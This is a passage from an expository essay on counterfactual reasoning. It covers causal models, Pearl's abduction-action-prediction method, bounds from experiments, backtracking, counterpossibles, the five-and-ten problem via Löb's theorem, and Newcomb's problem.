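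The laws and the past leave it to chance whether the plate would have fallen, so this reply needs something else to make it true that it would have. Some philosophers accept basic facts about what would have happened, which nothing else explains. On their view, if nobody tosses a coin, there is still a fact about how it would have landed, though nobody can find out what it is. Hájek calls this view counterfactism, and in *Contra counterfactism* he traces it to the Molinists, theologians who held that God knows what every free creature would have chosen in any situation. He finds some virtues in the view but rejects it. A clear drawback is that a complete description of everything that happens, plus all the laws of nature, would still leave out a vast number of facts.

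Leitgeb (2009), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals*, avoids both extra facts and scepticism by allowing exceptions. He proposes that "if the match were struck, it would light" is true when the probability of its lighting, given that someone strikes it, is high. A counterfactual about the plate can then be true despite the tiny chance of its flying sideways. But if "high" means some fixed level below certainty, one of the safe inferences fails. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, the organisers cancel the draw, and 0.99 counts as high. By this standard, it is true that ticket 1 would have lost if they had held the draw, since its chance of losing was 0.999. The same is true of every other ticket. Joining these consequents gives the conclusion that every ticket would have lost, which is false because one would have won.

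Another reply to Hájek is that his principle proves too much. *A Direct Argument from Counterfactual Skepticism to Future Skepticism* draws parallels between claims about what would have happened and what will happen, and concludes that anyone who accepts his view should also accept that we know very little about the future. If a tiny chance of flying sideways makes it false that the plate would have fallen, it is hard to see how someone about to drop a plate can know that it will fall. This makes scepticism about counterfactuals harder to accept, but it doesn't identify the mistaken step in Hájek's argument. In *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, Boylan observes that opponents mostly only defend against the sceptic's arguments, assuming that a view so hard to accept will go away by itself, and he questions that confidence.

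In practice, a reasoner who sides with Hájek may behave much like one who doesn't. Both can agree that the plate would have had an overwhelming chance of falling, and both will hold on to it. Hájek wants to replace talk of the most similar worlds with talk of conditional chances. The dispute does matter, though, to theories that need counterfactuals to be true. If there was a tiny chance that Suzy's window would have shattered without her throw, then on Hájek's view the simple counterfactual theory of causation implies that her throw didn't cause the window to shatter.

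### What makes worlds similar?

Stalnaker expected context, rather than logic, to determine which worlds are closest. He compared choosing a selection function to choosing whom "everyone" covers when someone says that everyone has arrived. The word has one meaning, and context settles which people the speaker means. Similarly, the people who disagree about Caesar in Korea may have different selection functions in mind.

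A reasoner can still use evidence, rather than taste, to evaluate a counterfactual. Stalnaker imagines an employee who wonders what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. The employee has in mind a world with the same history until yesterday and the same boss, with the same habits and moods. He can therefore learn about that world by asking the boss's secretary what mood the boss was in, or by watching how the boss responds to someone else's request. But this evidence is relevant only because he has chosen to keep the boss's character the same.

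Some writers have questioned whether similarity is the right notion. Hájek argues that it often conflicts with probability and has trouble with antecedents that contain "or", which linguists have studied with a story about two light switches. Even with a simple antecedent and exact probabilities, the theory's logic permits very different answers, depending on which world is taken to be closest. Suppose the doctor decides instead that the no-drug world is closest to the world where the patient takes the drug, lacks the gene and stays ill. The 0.5 then moves to that world, and the probability that the drug would have cured the patient drops from 0.7 to 0.2. The doctor's beliefs about what actually happened haven't changed, and she still obeys all four of Stalnaker's conditions. Her mistake is to suppose that if the patient had taken a pill, the patient would have had different genes. To rule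 that out, the doctor needs to know what causes what, which is the information a causal model contains.

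## How does a causal model answer a counterfactual question?

Stalnaker's rules allowed the doctor to suppose that a pill would have changed her patient's genes, but a causal model would not have, because the drug doesn't appear in the equation for the gene. If she changes only whether the patient took the drug, the patient's genes stay the same, and the answer is 0.7.

Pearl's method makes this kind of reasoning systematic. The reasoner starts with a causal model, some facts about what happened, and an antecedent that sets one or more variables. She then takes three steps:

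1. Abduction: she uses the facts to work out how likely each setting of the background factors was.
2. Action: she deletes the equation for each variable in the antecedent and gives that variable the value she is supposing.
3. Prediction: she keeps the background factors from the abduction step and solves the remaining equations.

### Silencing the alarm

The bacon model has three equations, "B = U_B", "S = B and U_S" and "N = S or U_N", and its background factors U_B, U_S and U_N are true with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. This morning someone cooked bacon, the alarm went off and the neighbours complained. What would have happened if someone had silenced the alarm?

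In the abduction step, the reasoner infers that U_B must have been true, since someone cooked bacon, and that U_S must have been true, since the alarm went off. The alarm alone would have disturbed the neighbours, so the probability of U_N stays at 0.1. In the action step, she replaces "S = B and U_S" with "S = false". Then she solves the other equations. B still equals U_B, so the probability that someone would have cooked bacon is 1. N is now true only if U_N is, so the probability that something would have disturbed the neighbours is 0.1.

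The counterfactual differs from a forecast. Someone who plans to disconnect the alarm tomorrow should give bacon a probability of 0.9, because she doesn't yet know what anyone will cook. The counterfactual has a probability of 1 because she already knows what happened this morning.

The answer also depends on which facts she knows. Suppose she knows only that something disturbed the neighbours, which had a probability of 0.829. Their complaint is now slight evidence of another noise, so the probability of U_N rises from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.829, or about 0.12. That is also the probability that something would have disturbed them if the alarm had been silenced.

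The reasoner can also do the same calculation in a single diagram, called a twin network. As Lucas and Kemp explain, it contains two copies of B, S and N, one for the actual world and one for the counterfactual world. Both copies depend on the same U_B, U_S and U_N. The reasoner enters what she knows into the actual half. In the counterfactual half, she removes the arrows into S and sets S to false. Any standard algorithm for calculating probabilities in a network will then give the answer. Without the change to S, the two halves would match, since the same background factors determine both.

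### Three principles, and a comparison with Lewis

A causal model can also replace a similarity ranking of possible worlds. In *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, Halpern (2011) considers a forest fire that broke out after lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a match. In the closest world without the match, the forest still burns if either cause was enough to start a fire, but not if the wood was so wet that a fire needed both. The equation for the fire determines which world is closest, so the reasoner needn't judge overall similarity.

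Counterfactuals in causal models satisfy three principles that help to compare them with Lewis's. Y_x = y means "if someone had set X to x, Y would have been y", and Y_xw = y means "if someone had set X to x and W to w, Y would have been y".

| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | X_xw = x | If someone had set X to x, X would have been x, whatever else she set. |
| Composition | If W_x = w and Y_x = y, then Y_xw = y | Forcing W to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. |
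| Reversibility | If Y_xw = y and W_xy = w, then Y_x = y | With X set to x, if setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make W equal w, then Y would have been y without either of these further settings. |

The bacon model illustrates composition. If nobody had cooked bacon, the alarm would have been silent, so disconnecting it as well would not have changed what the neighbours heard.

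Reversibility is less obvious, and the closest-worlds theory doesn't guarantee it. Halpern's counterexample uses three abstract variables, but it can be retold as a story about a party that never took place. Suppose that in the closest world with a party, nobody comes. In the next closest, Otto and Anna both come, and worlds where only one of them comes are further away. Then if there had been a party and either of them had come, the other would have come too. Reversibility then implies that Otto would have come if there had been a party, but in the closest world with a party he stays at home.

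Acyclic causal models, which have no feedback, don't allow this combination. In such a model, at least one guest's decision doesn't depend on the other's. Suppose Anna's doesn't depend on Otto's. If she would have come to the party given that Otto came, she would have come anyway, and then Otto would have come too.

Galles and Pearl (1998), in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals*, showed that composition and effectiveness are enough to characterise counterfactuals in acyclic models. Both principles also hold on Lewis's theory, so Galles and Pearl concluded that acyclic models add no restrictions to his. Halpern objects that reversibility holds in every acyclic model but not in every ranking of worlds. Their conclusion is right only for rankings in which the variables have a suitable causal order. For any acyclic causal model, Halpern constructs a ranking of this kind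 that makes the same counterfactuals true, and he shows that every such ranking has a matching acyclic model. Acyclic models therefore correspond to a special class of Lewis's rankings.

Causal models are harder to compare with Lewis's rankings of possible worlds when they contain feedback, meaning that variables affect each other. Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, gives the examples of supply and demand and of rabbit and wolf populations. With feedback, the equations may have several solutions or none. If each of two guests comes to a party exactly when the other does, the equations allow both to come or neither. One remedy is to date the variables, so that today's rabbit population depends on yesterday's wolf population, which removes the circularity. But Halpern also found models with feedback that always have a single solution and yet violate a law of Lewis's logic,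 so no ranking of worlds can reproduce them.

Pearl is closer to Stalnaker than to Lewis in one respect. Once the values of the background factors are fixed, an acyclic model gives every variable exactly one value. Markus's *Electronic Supplementary Material to Accompany Causal Effects and Counterfactual Conditionals* shows that Pearl's axioms therefore imply conditional excluded middle, which Lewis rejected. Unlike Lewis, Pearl also puts causes into the model from the start. His theory therefore can't be used to explain causation, as Lewis wanted to do, but that is no drawback for a reasoner who already knows some causes and only wants the right answer.

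### What perfect experiments leave open

Causal knowledge can come from experiments, but even perfect experiments may not determine which counterfactuals are true. Suppose a doctor tosses a fair coin to decide whether each patient gets a treatment (X = 1) or not (X = 0), and then records whether the patient recovers (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). Recovery also depends on a hidden factor U, which behaves like another fair coin. Here are two possible equations for recovery:

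| | Y = U | Y = 1 exactly when X differs from U |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with treatment | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Recovery rate without treatment | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| U for a treated patient who recovered | 1 | 0 |
| Would she have recovered without treatment? | Yes | No |

If Y = U, the treatment has no effect on anyone. Under the other equation, it affects everyone, curing half of the patients and preventing the other half from recovering. Yet both equations lead to the same results in any experiment on X and Y, however many patients take part.

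Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment at the same time. Giving it to her on one day and withholding it on another doesn't solve this, because her condition may have changed. Markus notes that in Donald Rubin's theory of causal effects, one person at two times counts as two different cases.

Experiments can still narrow the answer. Following Pearl, *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) divides the ways Y can respond to X into four types. In the medical case, some patients would recover with or without treatment, some only with it, some only without it, and some not at all. Suppose a randomized experiment finds that 90 per cent of treated patients recover, and 80 per cent of untreated ones. How likely is it that a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without treatment?

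Her recovery means that she is one of the patients who recover either way or one of those who recover only with treatment. Together they make up 90 per cent of patients. The answer is therefore the share who recover either way, divided by 0.9. This share can't be more than 0.8, because only 80 per cent recover without treatment. It also can't be less than 0.7, because 10 per cent fail to recover with treatment and 20 per cent without it, so at most 30 per cent fail in at least one of the two conditions. Both extremes fit the experiment:

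| Type of patient | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Recovers only with treatment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0.1 | 0 |
| Never recovers | 0 | 0.1 |
| Would have recovered anyway, given that she recovered with treatment | 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78 | 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89 |

In general, if p is the success rate with X = 1 and q the rate with X = 0, the probability that Y would still have been 1 lies between these limits:

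max(0, p + q − 1) / p and min(p, q) / p

When p and q are both one half, the limits are 0 and 1, so we learn nothing from the experiment about the individual patient. *Causal graphs and counterfactuals*, a forum post, gives an example with narrower limits. B matches A 75 per cent of the time, whatever the value of A, and in this case both are observed to be 0. By the same method, the probability that B would have been 1 if A had been 1 is between two thirds and 1.

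An interval is sometimes enough to make a decision. In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl considers the legal standard that a defendant is liable only if it is "more probable than not" that his action caused the harm. Suppose that in an experiment, 90 per cent of the people who take a drug get a rash, as do 80 per cent of those who don't. The probability that someone who took the drug and got a rash would have avoided it without the drug is between 0.11 and 0.22, so she should lose her case. But if the rates were 50 and 30 per cent, the probability would be between 0.4 and 1, and the experiment alone couldn't settle the case.

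Further knowledge can shrink the interval to a point. If the doctor also knows that the treatment never prevents anyone from recovering, then everyone who would recover without it would also recover with it. The share who recover either way must then be 0.8, and the answer is 0.89. Experiments are enough to answer some counterfactuals without any such assumption, and Shpitser and Pearl work out exactly which ones in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*.

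An ideal reasoner who lacks such knowledge may therefore have to give an interval rather than a single probability. She could get a single probability by assigning probabilities to the rival models. For example, if she thinks the two coin models are equally likely, she can say that the treated patient who recovered had a one-half probability of recovering without treatment. But both models predict the same results, so no experiment of this kind will change their relative probability for her, and her answer will always depend on the opinion she started with. An interval lets readers distinguish what the evidence supports from what she has added.

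### If nothing hidden decides the outcome

The division into four types assumes that something about each patient determines whether she would recover with treatment and whether she would recover without it. Pearl makes this assumption throughout his work. In his view, the probabilities in a causal model measure our ignorance of details, such as a person's physiology and history, that together determine the outcome.

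If a background factor decided the toss of Morgenbesser's coin, Pearl's method gives the popular answer that Lucky would have won by betting on heads. The reasoner infers from the result that the factor favoured heads, then changes the bet and leaves the factor alone. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) holds fixed whatever the antecedent doesn't causally influence, as does the popular repair of Lewis's ranking. But in the photon version of the case, there is no background factor to infer.

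The statistician Philip Dawid has long objected to Pearl's assumption. According to Beckers, Dawid thinks that many of Pearl's hidden factors don't correspond to anything real, and that the counterfactuals that depend on them are meaningless.

Beckers agrees about the hidden factors and argues that they can be unreal even in a deterministic world. His argument works for a simple system whose most detailed possible description is a variable X that can be 1, 2 or 3, with an effect Y that always equals X. A coarser model records only whether X is 1. When it isn't, Y may be 2 or 3, so the coarse model is probabilistic even though the system is deterministic. Pearl would add a hidden factor to decide between 2 and 3. But in his models any value of one background factor can occur with any value of another, so the hidden factor could also take different values when X is 1. This would split X = 1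 into several distinct states, although by assumption no more detailed description exists.

Beckers, however, rejects the view that the counterfactuals are meaningless. He proposes that if a chancy model includes every cause, what happens to a person under one treatment is independent of what would have happened under the other. Suppose nothing hidden affects recovery, and each patient has a 0.9 chance of recovering with treatment and a 0.8 chance without it. A treated patient's recovery is then no evidence about how she would have done without treatment, so the probability that she would have recovered anyway is 0.8, which is inside the interval from 0.78 to 0.89. A reasoner who suspects hidden causes but doesn't know how they work should still use the interval, but one who knows there are none can use Beckers's proposal to get a single probability.

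### Choosing the variables

The method takes the list of variables as given, and a bad list can lead to wrong answers. Beckers discusses a pool example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. A cue ball hits two balls, one in line with the left pocket and the other in line with the right. Suppose a model records only whether the cue ball hit them. Even among shots where it did, learning that the left ball went in changes the probability that the right one did. The model contains no cause that explains this connection, so anyone who treats the two balls' background factors as independent will make mistakes.

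The usual reply is to choose better variables. If the model includes the cue ball's exact momentum, the connection has an explanation. Beckers answers that this helps little in practice without a way to recognise the right variables, and he thinks nobody has one that doesn't beg the question. It is also unclear what the finer variables would be for causes like inflation or civil war, since nobody has decided exactly which microscopic states of the world count as a civil war.

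He does suggest that every variable should stand for a real property, and that it should make sense to set each one independently of the others. A model of the bacon example shouldn't include both "the alarm is silent" and "the alarm makes a noise", because nobody could make both true. Beckers adds that we can sometimes know we have included every cause when we built the system ourselves, as with a manufacturing process or a computer program.

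These conditions don't single out one correct model. The closest-worlds theory has a similar gap, since it leaves the ranking of worlds to context. But a causal model at least makes the reasoner's assumptions explicit, so others can challenge a missing variable or a doubtful arrow.

### Antecedents that don't say what to set

Pearl's method requires specifying which variables to set and to what values. "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots" specifies neither, because it leaves open which composer would have changed nationality. Halpern gives another example, of a politician who would have won if he had chosen a different running mate or spent his campaign money more wisely. Markus adds claims about whole groups, such as "if one stock plunges, they all will", for which Pearl's theory has no ready-made rule.

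Vandenburgh's *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals* offers a way to handle many of these antecedents. He considers every way of changing the background factors that makes the antecedent true and includes no unnecessary changes. The counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in every case. To make the composers compatriots as Frenchmen or Italians, we can either make Bizet Italian or make Verdi French. Bizet is Italian in only one of these cases, so it is false that he would have been Italian if the two had been compatriots, as Lewis's account also holds.

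Vandenburgh's proposal gives up part of Lewis's logic. Suppose three switches control two lights. The left light is on if switch 1 or switch 2 is on, and the right light is on if switch 2 or switch 3 is on. All the switches are off. The two minimal ways to turn on the right light are to turn on switch 2 alone or switch 3 alone, and both leave switch 1 off. So if the right light were on, switch 1 would be off. The left light might also be on, since switch 2 controls both lights. Lewis's theory therefore implies that if both lights were on, switch 1 would still be off. But turning on switches 1 and 3 is another minimal way to light both, because neither switch is enough by itself. So Vandenburgh's account implies that switch 1 might be on if both lights were.

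A reasoner could restore Lewis's inference in this case by preferring the possibility with fewer changes, since using switch 2 takes one change and using switches 1 and 3 takes two. But the number of changes depends on how she divides the system into variables, so it is a weak reason for that preference.

Assigning probabilities is harder still, because the reasoner also has to decide how likely each way of making the antecedent true would be. According to Beckers, Pearl concluded in 2017 that any precise answer requires ad hoc assumptions. Here too, the reasoner may be justified in giving only an interval.

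### Should the past ever change?

Pearl's method never changes the causes of the supposed event. Vandenburgh explains why with the example of a central banker considering an interest rate cut. Central banks normally cut rates in response to economic conditions. If the banker assumes the conditions that usually accompany a cut, she will credit her decision with effects that come from those conditions. She should instead take the economy as it is now and ask how a cut would change it.

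This is a good argument against backtracking in decisions, but some counterfactuals seem to require it. In one of Pearl's examples, a court decides whether to order an execution. If it does, a captain signals to two marksmen, who both fire. They never fire without a signal. On a day when the court orders nothing, it seems true that if one marksman had fired, the captain would have signalled. But Pearl's method makes the marksman fire without changing anything earlier, so the captain still doesn't signal and the other marksman doesn't fire.

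In 2005, Eric Hiddleston proposed an alternative that allows backtracking. As Vandenburgh describes it, Hiddleston keeps all the causal laws and makes the antecedent true by changing events in a way that is "as minor and as late as is lawfully possible". The laws can be probabilistic. In his example, someone lights the fuse of a cannon, which then has a 95 per cent chance of exploding. An explosion always causes a flash and a bang, and neither happens without one. The cannon explodes, and the question is what would have happened if there had been no flash.

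| | Was the fuse lit? | Was there an explosion? | Was there a bang? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hiddleston | Yes | No | No |

Pearl's method removes only the flash. Hiddleston's laws don't allow an explosion without a flash, so his method has to remove the explosion too, and with it the bang. It can leave the fuse lit, because a lit fuse sometimes fails to set off the cannon.

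The psychologist Lance Rips later extended this theory to probabilities. Lucas and Kemp illustrate his version with an alarm that goes off whenever someone cooks bacon, which has a probability of 0.9, or burns toast, which has a probability of 0.3. Today nobody did either. If the alarm had gone off, would someone have cooked bacon? The two minimal changes are cooking bacon without burning toast and burning toast without cooking bacon. Counting them equally gives bacon a probability of one half, and weighting them by how likely they are gives about 0.95. Both calculations leave out the case where someone did both, which has a probability of 0.27, compared with only 0.03 for burning toast alone. A reasoner who takes probabilities into account has no obvious reason to ignore the more probable case just because it involves an extra change.

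Hiddleston's theory also has trouble with ordinary forward reasoning. Suppose nobody lit the fuse. His theory makes it false that the cannon would have exploded if someone had, because his laws always allow a lit cannon not to explode. Vandenburgh avoids this by adding a background factor for whatever stops a lit cannon from exploding. When the factor is absent, which is 95 per cent of the time, the counterfactual is true. A reasoner who doesn't know whether it was absent can therefore give the counterfactual a probability of 0.95.

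Vandenburgh's account also permits backtracking, because he keeps the equations and changes only background factors. For the central banker, he adds a factor that affects interest rates but not economic conditions. Economists already include such factors in their models and call them monetary policy shocks. The banker can then suppose that a shock lowered interest rates while economic conditions stayed the same. If every variable has a factor of this kind, and the reasoner always changes the one nearest to the antecedent, she gets the same answers as Pearl for the antecedents he covers. On this view, Pearl's ban on backtracking becomes a preference for some explanations of the antecedent over others. The choice of variables therefore matters even more. If a marksman might fire without orders, the model needs a factor for that, and it is no longer true that the captain would have signalled.

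Most counterfactuals leave several such explanations open. Under the bacon model's laws, the alarm could have been silent because nobody cooked, because the smoke drifted away, or both. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) keeps the causal laws the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds and lets the background factors differ, so a reasoner needs some rule for how they may differ. If she samples every background factor from scratch and keeps only the cases where the alarm is silent, the probability of bacon is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47, whereas Pearl's method gave 1.

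Recent work proposes other rules. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) limits which factors can vary, because unrestricted backtracking may change some that have nothing to do with the antecedent. In the bacon model, for example, a reasoner could let U_B and U_S vary but hold U_N fixed, since other noises have no bearing on whether the alarm goes off. *Transporting the Past* (2026) treats backtracking as a problem of moving probability from the background conditions that fit the facts to conditions that would produce the antecedent, while keeping the total distance moved as small as possible. As with Lewis's imaging, the result depends on how the reasoner measures distance, and therefore on a judgment of similarity.

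Park, Yang and Icard (2026) separate counterfactuals from interventions in *Counterfactual spaces*. They treat the actual and counterfactual worlds as parts of one larger probability space, in which intervening is optional. A reasoner can then state precisely how she thinks the two worlds are related, but she still has to decide what view to take.

A reasoner should choose between supposing an intervention and backtracking based on the question's purpose. If a banker wants to know what a rate cut would achieve, she should suppose an intervention, because cutting the rate would be one. If an engineer hears that a reliable alarm would have been silent on a normal morning, and wants to know what that morning would have been like, he should backtrack from the silence to its causes. When the question doesn't determine which method to use, a reasoner can give both answers and state the assumption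 behind each.

Accounts that keep every law also have trouble with antecedents that violate one. Suppose the cannon had exploded without a flash. No setting of the background factors produces this combination, so Vandenburgh's account has no cases to check and counts every counterfactual with this antecedent as true. Pearl's method avoids the problem because it can replace the equation for the flash and leave the explosion unchanged. But it still requires that some assignment of values to the variables make the antecedent true.

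## How can a reasoner suppose something it could prove to be false?

No assignment of values to variables makes 7 + 5 equal 13, so Pearl's method has no way to evaluate a counterfactual that begins "if 7 + 5 had been 13". Philosophers call a counterfactual a counterpossible when its antecedent could not have been true. Their favourite example is about the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought he had squared the circle. Mathematicians later proved that nobody can do this with a ruler and compass. Now compare two claims, which the philosopher Daniel Nolan introduced:

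- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would not have cared.

Most people reject "would have cared" and accept "would not have cared", but on the closest-worlds theory both are true. There is no possible world where Hobbes squares the circle, so there is no world where he squares it and the consequent is false.

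This flaw may matter little in the geometrical example, since few people need to know the answer, but it matters much more when the reasoner is a computer program that knows its own code. What a deterministic program does with a given input is a mathematical fact. If the program will choose one option, then the supposition that it chooses another is mathematically false, like 7 + 5 = 13, and the program may be able to prove that it is false.

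### Are all counterpossibles true?

Williamson's *Counterpossibles* defends the standard view that counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals with impossible antecedents, are all true. On the usual approach, the truth of "if A, C" depends only on which possible worlds make A true and which of those also make C true. If A is impossible, no possible worlds make A true, so the choice of C makes no difference, and counterpossibles are either all true or all false. But "if A had been the case, A would have been the case" is surely true even when A is impossible, so they are all true.

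He also appeals to mathematical proofs that start from an impossible supposition. If there were a largest prime number, p, then multiplying together all the whole numbers up to p and adding 1 would give a prime, because dividing the result by any prime up to p leaves a remainder of 1. But if there were a largest prime number, p, the result would also not be prime, because it is larger than p. Mathematicians accept both of these counterpossibles and conclude that there is no largest prime. Anyone who thinks an impossible supposition can't have contradictory consequences has to reject one of them.

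Williamson explains the reaction to the Hobbes pair with a rule of thumb. Once people accept "if A, C", they reject "if A, not-C". The rule works whenever A is possible, so people rarely notice that it fails when A is impossible. He compares the pair to "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs", which sounds false but which logicians count as true because there are no dolphins in Oxford.

A counterpossible can be true on this view without being useful. "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true, but Andrew Wiles could not have cited it to shorten his proof of the theorem, because nobody could have known it was true without already having a proof. This is little help to someone making a decision, because if every claim about what would follow from an impossible option is true, those claims give her no reason to prefer one option to another.

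### Impossible worlds

Opponents of the standard view add impossible worlds, which the encyclopedia article *Impossible Worlds* introduces as ways things could not have been. A counterpossible can then be false, because its consequent may be false in the closest impossible worlds where its antecedent is true. Berto et al. use a theory of this kind in *Williamson on Counterpossibles* to answer Williamson's arguments. Nolan suggested that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one, so adding impossible worlds does not change how ordinary counterfactuals are evaluated.

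It is hard to say what happens in an impossible world. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, argue that this depends on the kind of impossibility. Many philosophers think gold must have atomic number 79. Someone who supposes that it had atomic number 50 still reasons by ordinary logic, and may conclude that it would still have been a metal. Huang and Wen therefore separate worlds that break only necessities of this kind from worlds where logic fails. Where logic fails, their system doesn't require the truth of a complex sentence to depend on the truth of its parts in any particular way, so "A" can be true while "A or B" is false.

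This prevents a contradiction from implying everything, but it doesn't determine what a false statement of arithmetic *would* imply. If a reasoner keeps ordinary logic and all the axioms of arithmetic, she can derive a contradiction from the statement, and then anything. To avoid this, she has to decide which axioms or rules of logic to give up. This is Goodman's problem of which facts to keep, except that the facts now include the axioms of arithmetic.

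Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, describes one area of mathematics where there is a good answer. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that some problems can't be solved by any algorithm. One is the validity problem, which is to decide whether a sentence of standard logic is logically valid. Others are the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop, and the problem of deciding which statements of arithmetic are true. Mathematicians have compared the difficulty of these problems by imagining a computer with an "oracle", a device that correctly answers every question about one of them. With an oracle for the validity problem, a computer could solve the halting problem but could not decide all of arithmetic. So Jenny accepts the first of these claims and rejects the second:

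- If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could solve the halting problem.
- If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could decide which statements of arithmetic are true.

No algorithm could have solved the validity problem, so both claims are counterpossibles, and on Williamson's view both are true. Jenny replies that every unsolvable problem would then count as reducible to every other, which would destroy a subject that textbooks introduce with counterfactuals like these.

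A defender of the standard view could say that mathematicians are talking about something possible, such as a machine that does its first step in a minute, its next in half a minute, and so on, finishing infinitely many steps in two minutes. Such a machine could solve the validity problem by listing every valid sentence. But Jenny points out that it could also solve certain pairs of problems where an oracle for either one doesn't help solve the other. Claims about these machines therefore don't match the claims that mathematicians make.

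Jenny replaces possible worlds with a mathematical ranking of what an algorithm could solve. To suppose that the validity problem is solvable, a reasoner moves up the ranking only as far as she must. It is then true that if the validity problem were solvable, the halting problem would be too, but false that arithmetical truth would also be decidable. Counterfactuals whose antecedents are outright contradictions still all come out true. Jenny's proposal is convincing because the theory of computability already supplies the ranking. Nobody has found a comparable ranking for suppositions about what a particular program will do.

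### Five dollars or ten

The five-and-ten problem shows what can go wrong when a program uses ordinary proofs to compare its options. A robot can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and knows that each bill is worth its face value. The program works like this:

1. Search for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars".
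2. If a proof turns up where x is greater than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

This looks safe, since the ten is worth more. But the "if" in these statements is the material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false. Let S be the statement "if the robot takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0". The robot can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
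2. Then the robot will find it and take the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. Taking the five gets it $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The robot doesn't take the ten, so the second half of S is true as well, because its antecedent is false.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof of S, then S is true.

This doesn't yet prove S, because the robot has only *supposed* that a proof exists. But by Löb's theorem, if a system containing basic arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) emphasises, the system itself must prove this conditional, and our believing it isn't enough. The robot has just proved the conditional, so there is a proof of S. The robot finds that proof and takes the five.

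The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S is true". Sentences like this exist in arithmetic because arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs.

1. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, because it can check proofs.
2. From L and the fact that L is provable, it can prove S.
3. So if L is provable, S is provable.
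4. The system has already proved that if S is provable, S is true. So if L is provable, S is true.
5. But that is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
6. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and so it can prove S.

A real program has to stop searching eventually, but a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result if the limit is high enough.

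The robot has made no logical mistake. S is true because the robot leaves the ten on the table, but it is true only because the robot acts on it. The robot was trying to work out what would happen if it took the ten, and a material conditional with a false antecedent doesn't provide that information.

One repair is the "chicken rule", under which the robot immediately takes any bill it proves it won't take. The robot can then no longer show that a proof of S would make it take the five. It would first have to rule out that the chicken rule would make it take the ten, which would require proving that its own axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

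Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Math for AI safety* discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. If there were a proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other, both would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that there is such a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of results like this. It also proves that no opponent can exploit a program that defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, because the proof system proves only true statements. The FairBots' proof also makes its own conclusion true, but this is harmless because neither program is evaluating what would happen if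 it did something else.

### Newcomb's problem

The right answer to the five-and-ten problem is obvious, but getting a program to reach it is difficult. People disagree about the answer to Newcomb's problem because they disagree about what an agent should suppose when she considers an option.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* presents Newcomb's problem as a game show. A contestant gets to keep an opaque box and can also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Yesterday a very reliable oracle predicted her choice. If the oracle predicted that she would take only the opaque box, that box now contains $1,000,000; otherwise it is empty. She is 99 per cent confident that the prediction was correct, whichever choice she makes, and she knows that her choice can't affect it.

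According to evidential decision theory, she should treat each option as if she had just learned that she would choose it:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She should therefore take one box. According to causal decision theory, she should instead ask what would happen if she chose each option, leaving alone everything that her choice doesn't affect. If p is the probability that the million is already in the opaque box, her expected winnings are:

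- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is. Kment gives another argument for taking both. If the contestant could see inside the opaque box, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. She knows this already, so it seems she should follow the advice of her better-informed self.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory. A contestant who follows it should consider each option by supposing that the theory itself recommends that option. If it recommended taking one box, everyone who follows it would do so, and the oracle would probably have foreseen this.

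| Theory | What she supposes when she considers taking one box | What is then in the opaque box | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | She has learned that she will take one box | Probably $1,000,000 | One box |
| Causal | She takes one box, and everything her choice doesn't affect stays the same | Whatever is there now | Both boxes |
| Functional | Functional decision theory recommends taking one box | Probably $1,000,000 | One box |

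Evidential and functional decision theory give different recommendations when both boxes are transparent. If the contestant can see the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there, so on the evidential theory she should take both boxes. On the functional theory she should still take only the box with the million, because if the theory recommended taking both, the oracle would probably have left that box empty.

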